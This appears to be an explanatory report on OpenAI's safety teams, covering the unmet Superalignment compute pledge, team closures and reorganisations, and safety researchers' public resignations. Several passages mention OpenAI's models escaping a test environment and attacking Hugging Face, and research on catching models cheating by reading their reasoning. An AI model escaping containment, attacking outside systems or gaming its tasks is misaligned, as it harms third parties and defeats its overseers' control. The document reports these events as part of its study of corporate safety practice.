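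OpenAI did not say who would calculate the share or check that the company delivered it. It was also not entirely clear which teams would receive the compute. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, including teams that would bring new methods into products. It also described the effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. A reader in 2023 could reasonably conclude that the compute was for controlling superintelligence, whichever team did the work, and that filters for ChatGPT would not count toward the pledge.

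### What the team received

About six people familiar with the Superalignment team, none of whom Kahn named, told him that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassess every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget rounds could apply for extra capacity, which OpenAI called "flex" compute, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

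According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The budget process made the four-year promise hard to keep. A team whose chips are allocated quarterly has to compete for them sixteen times in four years, each time against projects with release dates. Executives could abandon the pledge without announcing it by deciding each quarter that something else was more urgent.

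The team did get some research done. In December 2023 it published experiments on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 performed better than the weaker model, though usually not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

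Leike made the same complaint under his own name. A person from the team also told another reporter that OpenAI had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, according to a summary by the news digest OODA Loop, though that report and Kahn's may share a source. Unnamed insiders can have grievances, and research teams nearly always want more chips than they get. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing a figure, but it did not offer Kahn one.

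Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five of them said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and the staff's threat to join Microsoft brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, and the sources said he no longer helped direct the team. In their view, he had been its only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had faced these problems from the start.

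Both accounts may be partly right, since executives could have refused requests from the beginning and refused more of them later. The disagreement bears on how much a powerful advocate can help a safety team. If access collapsed after November, Sutskever had been protecting the team, and it suffered when he lost standing. If the team had been short of chips all along, even a founder who made alignment his main work could not get OpenAI to deliver what it had publicly promised.

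### The two resignations

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Sutskever said he was confident in OpenAI's ability to build safe AI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He did not publicly support the complaint about compute, although he had co-led the team that was short of it.

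Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". For several months, he wrote, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research increasingly difficult.

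OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other parts of the company. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from several teams, who had left in the months before.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in public and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They stressed close feedback and rigorous testing, but Kahn does not report that they offered more chips. As Kahn read it, their approach would put much more weight on testing models already in development than on working out how to make future, more powerful models safe. This position was coherent, but it moved attention away from the problem for which OpenAI had promised the compute.

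Some of the team's projects survived the reorganisation. OpenAI put John Schulman in charge of alignment research until he left for Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2024 the company published a method that found 16 million patterns inside GPT-4, many of which people could interpret. Leike and Sutskever co-wrote the paper, which shows that much of the work predated their departure.

The resignations quickly led to changes in governance. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee under Altman less than two weeks after Leike's posts. The committee could recommend better procedures, but it was not a research team, and it put the chief executive in charge of overseeing his own company's safety decisions.

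On 22 July five US senators wrote to Altman, citing OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's investigation. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), they asked whether OpenAI planned to honor the 20 percent pledge and what steps it was taking to do so. If not, they asked what percentage of its compute went to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company was upholding its promise to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated the pledge on X the next day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators had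 asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was dropping the pledge, so Kwon could say it wasn't without giving one.

Kwon had a point about the team, since OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But he replaced "superintelligence alignment" with safety in general, which might include misuse filters, pre-release tests and other work that OpenAI needed for its products anyway. A company could meet that version of the pledge without funding any long-horizon research. "Four years" had also become "multiple years", which left no clear date for checking. A pledge that outsiders could enforce would have specified the total, the schedule and the kind of work that counted.

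In the same letter, Kwon promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. So public pressure that summer changed OpenAI's policy on departing staff and led to a new committee, but no report shows that it restored any of the Superalignment team's chips.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

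OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was closing it. He wrote that neither the world nor any frontier company was ready for AGI. He wanted to work on AI policy independently and publish more freely. The team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the company assigned the other members to existing teams.

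In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified about its closure in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's structure and founding mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs inside the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that achieving OpenAI's mission would be difficult "without that kind of work being done".

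Her testimony, as reported, also dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but Kahn's account, published within days of the closure in May, is more likely to be right. Her experience still illustrates how a company can lose a line of research while keeping everyone on the payroll, by offering them jobs doing different work.

During cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that AI development needed massive amounts of compute, like those Microsoft supplied to OpenAI. This raised a serious defence of the company's priorities, that commercial deals pay for the chips safety researchers use. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had given its safety teams enough compute.

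In September 2024, weeks before it closed its AGI Readiness team, OpenAI made Joshua Achiam its head of Mission Alignment. It announced the appointment on the day that Murati and McGrew, two of the executives involved in refusing chips to Superalignment, said they were leaving. Achiam's team had six or seven members. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its members to other jobs and made Achiam its chief futurist. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that he testified under that title in the Musk trial. By August he had left the company.

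Some outlets described Mission Alignment as a team working to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. OpenAI called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI. OpenAI's description fits the team's name and size better, since "mission alignment" can mean keeping an organisation true to its purpose. If OpenAI is right, closing the team removed an internal advocate for caution but took few, if any, chips from long-horizon research.

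### The reorganisation of 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and in 2024 succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems. His department handled model alignment, training rules for model behavior and tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain would run safety systems temporarily. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

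The dispute over Preparedness came a few weeks later. OpenAI had created that team in October 2023 to find out whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to devise safeguards. It is the team most closely tied to a formal protection, because OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company must test for and how it should respond. Most of this testing is of models that OpenAI has built or is about to release, so it falls largely outside long-horizon safety research.

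In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had moved responsibility for biological risk, cybersecurity and other areas to senior staff in existing teams. It described the change as "streamlining" before a planned stock-market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Altman had also asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business.

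OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*; ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article.

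The two sides largely agree on the new arrangement but disagree about whether specialists who sit in different teams and answer to one head of safety still make up a Preparedness team. Engadget refers to staff cuts, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed to work on the risks of AI that improves itself, according to the Italian news agency Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. OpenAI seems to have given up a group whose main job was to consider all the catastrophic risks together.

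### A lost champion, or safety built into research

One explanation is that a safety team loses its protection when the person who championed it leaves or loses influence. Superalignment fits this best, especially if Kahn's five sources are right that refusals increased after Sutskever lost his standing. AGI Readiness also closed as its leader left.

The later cases fit less well. Achiam and Scandinaro were both still at OpenAI after it broke up their teams. Stan reports that Heidecke left after the restructuring, so his departure may have been a result of the change rather than its cause. Evidently a champion must not only be present but also have influence over the people who allocate chips and staff, which Sutskever lost six months before he resigned.

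The safety systems department has outlasted both Weng and Heidecke. OpenAI can't release a model without somebody to test it and train it to refuse dangerous requests, so the department will need a head no matter who leaves. This matches the bargaining model. Superalignment had a more famous leader and a public promise of computing power, but its work could stop without delaying a release.

OpenAI's explanation is that safety work belongs inside model development. After the 2024 resignations, it said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a column for the technology publication The Information, Holmes took the idea seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

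Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can study it earlier and change how it learns, while a separate team may produce methods that nobody uses. Embedded researchers may also share the compute for a major training run instead of requesting their own. Being a separate team had not protected Superalignment's budget.

The drawback of integration is that an executive who answers for both research and safety has to choose between them whenever chips or senior staff run short. Safety work that also makes the next model more reliable will often get the resources. Work on controlling a system that doesn't exist yet is much less likely to get them, and once its researchers are scattered, nobody is responsible for noticing that it has stopped. Integration may therefore help near-term safety work while weakening long-term safety research.

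Publications offer some evidence that long-term work continued. In 2025 OpenAI researchers showed that they could catch models cheating by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. They also trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero, so that people could trace how the models reached an answer. These models were far too weak to sell, so the project served no obvious product. Papers can mislead, though, because they appear months or years after a company assigns the staff and chips, and they don't include the projects that executives turned down.

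Headcount would help if OpenAI counted people by what they work on. The useful figures are how many of the 25 people remaining on the Superalignment team in May 2024 were still studying how to control more capable systems a year or two later, and how many of those who stopped were replaced. Olson's estimate of OpenAI's safety staff doesn't break them down that way.

Figures on compute for safety work would be the best evidence, provided that OpenAI stated the total and kept the same definition of safety from year to year. A fair account would include the compute it moved to safety work in 2026. If integration works as the company describes, long-horizon projects should have kept a steady share of research compute since May 2024, including in the quarters before big releases. If these projects lost their protection when they lost Sutskever, that share should have dropped after November 2023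 and stayed low. OpenAI's quarterly budgets and its record of refused flex requests would show which happened, but the company has published neither.

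## Public resignations

Jan Leike was leaving OpenAI when he first told the public that his team had struggled for compute. Most researchers with a complaint make it inside the company, where managers can weigh it against their other priorities. A researcher who resigns and explains why also takes the complaint to recruits, customers and lawmakers. If they believe it, the company may change course to limit the damage. This has worked at least once, on a narrow question and within about a week. Resignations have been much less successful at winning chips or staff for long-horizon safety research.

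### Why a costly resignation persuades

Outsiders can't inspect a frontier company's unreleased models or budgets, and both the company and its critics can say what they like, but a sacrifice is harder to fake. Economists call an action a costly signal if it persuades because people who didn't mean it would be unwilling to take it. Michael Spence worked out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, a degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees harder to get.

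Suppose a researcher says that her company's work is dangerous. Let c be the pay and shares she gives up by resigning, and let b be what she gains whether or not she believes the warning, such as attention or a good next job. If she believes it, she also gains m, the value she puts on no longer taking part and on being free to speak. She then resigns if b + m is greater than c, while someone who doesn't believe the warning resigns only if b is greater than c. Her resignation therefore shows that she is sincere only if c is between b and b + m.

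Suppose b is 1 million dollars and m is 4 million. If leaving costs 3 million, the believer resigns and the cynic stays, so outsiders can infer that a researcher who resigns is a believer. If most of her shares have vested and leaving costs only half a million, the cynic would resign too, and outsiders can't tell which she is. If leaving costs 8 million, neither resigns. Very large share grants can therefore silence people who are sure of the danger, while making the few who leave anyway more convincing.

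Outsiders also have to be able to see what a researcher gives up by resigning. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". A writer for PC Gamer wondered whether "his stocks just vested". The writer was guessing, but nothing in the letter ruled it out.

Giving up a job in protest shows conviction, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Those who resign are also an unusual group. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, about ten would resign in protest if its work were fairly safe, and about forty if it were very dangerous. Since somebody would almost certainly resign in either case, a single resignation is weak evidence of how dangerous the work is. Outsiders would need to know how many people left for the same reason, and what those who stayed think.

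### How a company can absorb the damage

Even a warning that people believe may do the company little harm. Recruits who care about safety may go elsewhere, but companies rarely publish how many people turn them down. Customers may keep using the product even if they dislike what they read. Lawmakers can open an inquiry within days, but passing a law usually takes much longer.

A company under pressure will prefer concessions that cost little and that outsiders can see, such as a statement, a committee or an amended contract. More chips for interpretability research are expensive, and the public cannot see them unless the company publishes figures. After the departures of May 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that scandals had tarnished OpenAI's image and that the company seemed to be on the brink of a civil war. OpenAI formed a new safety committee, but its safety researchers still had no enforceable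 claim on compute.

Companies have a reason to respond to a resignation with a policy change even when the complaint is about resources, because a policy change can earn them public credit. A researcher who wants more chips would do better to demand that the company publish the share of its compute that goes to safety, since it could then get some public credit for raising that share.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

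Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026, although an early report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), gives the day as Monday. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he was 27 and British, had studied mathematics, had briefly tried commodity trading and had hardly any online presence. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so no safety team lost a member when he left.

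The financial cost of Coxon's resignation was unusually easy to see. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have waited two more months to collect the first shares. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said he was leaving the industry altogether. Because he had worked on pretraining at two frontier companies, the pay he could have earned in later jobs was probably a larger loss than the shares.

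He criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, although he still owned shares in OpenAI and so might have had a motive to hurt a rival. He said people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believed they had to win because no competitor would behave as responsibly.

Coxon described a general danger and did not report any particular misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. He rejected the label of whistleblower because he thought he had only said in public what researchers say to each other in private. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed at length in Turkish, he called for coordination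 between companies and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He did not ask for safety compute or staff in the thread.

The post had passed 115 million views by the next day and 150 million by 10 September, when Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not told readers what they should do. Later counts exceeded 170 million. These figures measure how often the post appeared on a screen, not how many people it persuaded.

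Two colleagues who kept their jobs then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said he was speaking for himself, not the company. Nolan describes him as head of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, while Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls him the company's scalable-oversight lead.

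These endorsements partly address the problem that people who resign are an unusual group. Anthropic could not easily dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer when the person in charge of the relevant research agreed with him. Hubinger and Marks still had jobs to lose, although they risked less than Coxon if their employer tolerated such remarks, as it seems to have done. They held much the same beliefs as Coxon but chose to stay. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment, and colleagues who thought the risk was small had less reason to post about it that week.

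Critics explain this candor differently. According to Axios, they say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor the largest companies. Coxon pointed to the shares he had given up to show that he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, an argument Hubinger and Marks could not make.

### What followed within a week

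Dario Amodei responded quickly, publishing his essay on pacing AI development on 12 September and committing Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with him and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until 2027, citing safety. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. President Trump answered that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and China dismissed the executives' concerns as fearmongering.

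Much of this was already under way. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and by Nolan's count more than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. On 9 September, three days before Altman confirmed the delay, Nolan reported that OpenAI's listing had slipped towards the following year. Senator Josh Hawley announced his investigation two days after Coxon's post, but it concerned the Hugging Face attack.

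A similar warning had much less effect in January 2025, when Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. Fortune (2025) reported that leading researchers echoed his fears. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that such warnings had little effect for years, until events such as the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's mathematical results made people more receptive.

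Lambert's account fits the comparison with Adler, and Coxon wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. His resignation probably influenced when the chief executives spoke and how many people listened. It is much harder to show that it caused them to adopt positions they would otherwise have rejected. An August draft of Amodei's essay would weaken the case for Coxon's influence, while messages showing that the company wrote it in response to his post would strengthen it.

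Both companies committed to outside evaluators, but neither commitment gave safety researchers any chips. If Coxon changed anything that week, it was the companies' public policy positions, which were what he had asked them to change.

Commercial harm is also hard to find. The day after Coxon resigned, Nolan reported that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could value it at close to $2 trillion, though that estimate may have predated Coxon's post. The company could still lose recruits who think as he did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found the resignation especially striking because Anthropic had made responsible development a core part of its identity, and Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon had joined partly for that reason.

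### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

The clearest success for a departing researcher came in 2024, from someone who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. For years, the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused stood to lose vested shares.

Vested shares are pay that an employee has already earned. At OpenAI they often made up most of what employees had been paid, so the clause threatened them with a large loss.

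Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher whose count of departures appears above, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign, which put at risk shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He then shared details with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who made the practice public in mid-May, as Leike was leaving.

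Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Jason Kwon repeated this position in his July letter to the senators.

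This complaint was unusually effective partly because reporters could check it against documents and OpenAI could fix it without giving up computing power or delaying a product. It also concerned all employees, whatever they thought about AI risk, because nearly all of them would leave one day. An executive who defended the clause would have been telling current staff that the company might take back their pay.

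The old agreements had also made departures harder for outsiders to interpret. A researcher who left quietly might have been content or might have signed one, but because the agreements were secret, most people would have assumed she was content. In the model, the clause added vested shares to c, which kept many people quiet and made Kokotajlo's refusal to sign very convincing. Now that OpenAI has dropped the clause, departing staff have less to lose by criticising it. The public should hear more warnings, though each is weaker evidence of conviction than his was.

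### Six resignations compared

| Who, and when | What leaving cost | Main complaint | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | His job; he risked vested shares worth most of his family's wealth | He had lost trust in OpenAI's conduct around AGI; he then exposed the exit agreements | Dropped the threat to vested shares and released most former staff from their promises |
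| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | His post leading a research team | Pressure to set aside "what matters most" | He named no specific decision for Anthropic to reverse |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Her job as a research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI says it will label ads and that they won't influence answers |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | His job, his first shares two months before they vested, and a career in the industry | Companies are racing to self-improving AI | Amodei largely agreed; Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators |
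| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | His job; he moved to a non-profit | Capabilities are advancing much faster than alignment | Google made no immediate comment |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, September 2026 | A senior job after three and a half years | A culture that releases systems first and fixes them later | OpenAI promised better security and monitoring, and more work with outside evaluators |

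None of these responses included compute or staff for long-horizon safety research. OpenAI did move compute to safety work in 2026, but this is hard to credit to a resignation because its models' attack on Hugging Face had given the company a more pressing reason.

Some of the complaints made in public resignations could not have led to an offer of more support for safety research. Hitzig explained her departure in an essay for The New York Times. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that OpenAI would break its promises about advertising once it depended on the revenue, and she compared its path to Facebook's. OpenAI could have fully resolved this complaint without changing anything for safety research. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was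 to let values govern actions. His job was probably closer to long-horizon research than Hitzig's, but his letter gave managers less to act on.

Robinson came closest to asking for safety research itself. He had helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He left in late September and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, which plan slowly and build in layers of protection. He also wrote that, before building more capable models, they needed "new science" to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

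That is a fair description of one goal of long-horizon safety research. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The company added that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. These measures may well be useful, but they mostly help contain and monitor existing models. Robinson had not named a budget or a number of researchers, so OpenAI could answer him without discussing either.

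### Leaving, staying and being heard

The most serious objection to resigning is that the company loses someone who argues for safety. A safety researcher who stays can push for one more week of testing or for a junior colleague's project without anyone outside hearing about it, and her successor may be less willing to do so. Coxon's departure did not weaken a safety team, but Chughtai's and Robinson's may have.

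Robinson had considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he said his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for anything so large. He concluded that better incentives had to come partly from outside, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Business Insider. An insider with little influence gives up little by leaving, but she may misjudge that influence, especially when exhausted. The arguments she lost are easier to remember than the bad ideas that nobody proposed because she was there.

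Researchers can leave a company and stay in the field. DNA's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He moved about three weeks before writing about it on 12 September, so Coxon's post did not cause his departure. METR was one of two organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that people outside a company can still examine what it does. However, an employee would often have seen more than these investigators did. WYSO reported that OpenAI gave them limited data and that they called their own review brief.

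Repetition may also dull the effect. Robinson opened his essay by conceding that his resignation had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. But Coxon drew far more attention than Adler had with a similar message twenty months earlier, so the public does not simply tire of each new warning. A series of departures can even be better evidence than a single one, because it gives outsiders some idea of how many insiders share the worry, provided they decide separately. If each resignation prompts the next, or an organisation arranges them, six warnings may contain little more information than one.

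Coxon faced suspicions of this kind. Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that a communications firm connected with AI safety advocates had tried to book him an interview on 9 September. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, Coxon had answered "Not at all", according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. He told the Hindustan Times that he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

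Both may be true, since he could have had help with interviews and still made his own decision to resign. He also gave up his shares either way. But if Pirate Wires is right, his denial made him easier to doubt on everything else. Robinson avoided this problem by saying at the outset that he had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, and that the decision to speak was his own.

General warnings have a different weakness, because they don't ask a company to do anything in particular. A company can agree that AI may be catastrophic, praise the person who said so and carry on. Amodei's agreement with Coxon did not by itself commit him to anything, whereas Kokotajlo's charge about the exit agreements forced OpenAI to either keep them or drop them. But a small demand, such as one for 500 more chips, would have sounded absurd beside a warning about human extinction, and no single company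 can grant what Coxon and Chughtai mainly wanted, which was an end to the race between companies. Their warnings make more sense as messages to lawmakers and to several companies at once.

The usual reply to these objections is that people who leave can speak freely. They have been freer to do so since OpenAI dropped its exit agreements, though they still have to keep company secrets. Hubinger and Marks showed that a researcher at Anthropic, at least, could say something just as alarming and keep her job. Staff elsewhere may have less freedom to speak. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Even if all three dismissals were justified, they may have made colleagues more careful about what they say.

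A resignation may also persuade colleagues to follow. Fortune (2024) lists eight OpenAI researchers, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever. They had been through the same cuts and upheavals, so they might have left anyway. Chughtai's post on 14 September borrowed Coxon's phrasing almost word for word, which shows that he had read it, but he had already resigned by then.

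If colleagues also resign, they make the loss of allies worse unless they bargain before they leave. Coxon seems to have understood this, since he ended his thread by asking researchers at the companies whether they should put their heads down because AI was coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

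## Pressure from employees who stay

Jacob Coxon addressed his closing question to people who still worked at the companies. An employee who stays keeps her pay, can still see unreleased models, and can raise the same complaint again. Managers can easily ignore an employee who complains alone. In 2026, though, a group of OpenAI employees objected to their president's political spending, and he gave up part of it.

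### Why numbers help

If a manager meets an unhappy researcher in private, her colleagues may never learn what she said, but managers can't keep a complaint private once it is posted on a shared internal channel. OpenAI's staff use Slack, a workplace messaging service, where one complaint can reach hundreds of people and anyone can reply. Everyone then sees how many colleagues agree, and managers know that everyone has seen it.

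A larger protest also reduces the risk to each person who joins. Suppose a company would dismiss at most three people over a protest, because it couldn't spare more. If ten people protest and it chooses among them at random, each has at most a 30 percent chance of being dismissed. If 400 protest, the chance is below 1 percent. But a company that wanted to stop a protest would dismiss the people who started it, so an organiser runs a much larger risk than the average.

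The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much can depend on a few people. It gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first signs a petition unprompted, the second follows her, the third follows them, and eventually all 100 sign. If the employee whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, only the first person signs. Opinion in the two groups is almost identical, but managers who saw the second petition would conclude that hardly anyone cared.

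Staff can also hurt a company without leaving it. In the bargaining model, a threat to resign works through f, the company's fallback, while discontent among those who stay lowers v, the value of the work itself. If a decision annoyed 100 researchers so much that each did work worth 29 million dollars a year instead of 30 million, the company would lose 100 million dollars a year, even if none of them had an outside offer. This pressure is limited because people who love their research seldom do it badly in protest.

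### The dispute over Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI, together gave another $50 million.

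The group had spent millions opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. In 2025 it and an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI rules. Many OpenAI researchers wanted more regulation, which their company's president was paying to prevent.

In the spring of 2026, employees complained to OpenAI's global affairs team about the company's link to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They also objected to some of OpenAI's own policy work, such as its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. One employee described a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain how OpenAI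 and the super PAC were connected.

OpenAI answered on 1 June with a blog post. Jason Kwon previewed it to employees first, according to internal Slack messages reported by Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The company wrote that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. It also criticised astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous one.

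Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, wrote that he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show the post to congressional staff. This was useful because anyone at OpenAI who argued for regulation in Washington had previously had to explain the company president's donation.

The concession was also easy to make and possibly incomplete. Transformer reported that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and that people in AI policy believed he had chosen one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had listed OpenAI among his four funders in a text message in May and later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates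 had never received money from OpenAI and that Vlasto and his co-leader made all the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement.

Within days of the post, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Two posed as people on opposite sides of the AI debate, according to *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, published in Lovely's own newsletter, Obsolete. OpenAI had just condemned tactics like these, so its employees could cite the accounts to anyone who thought the June statement had settled the matter.

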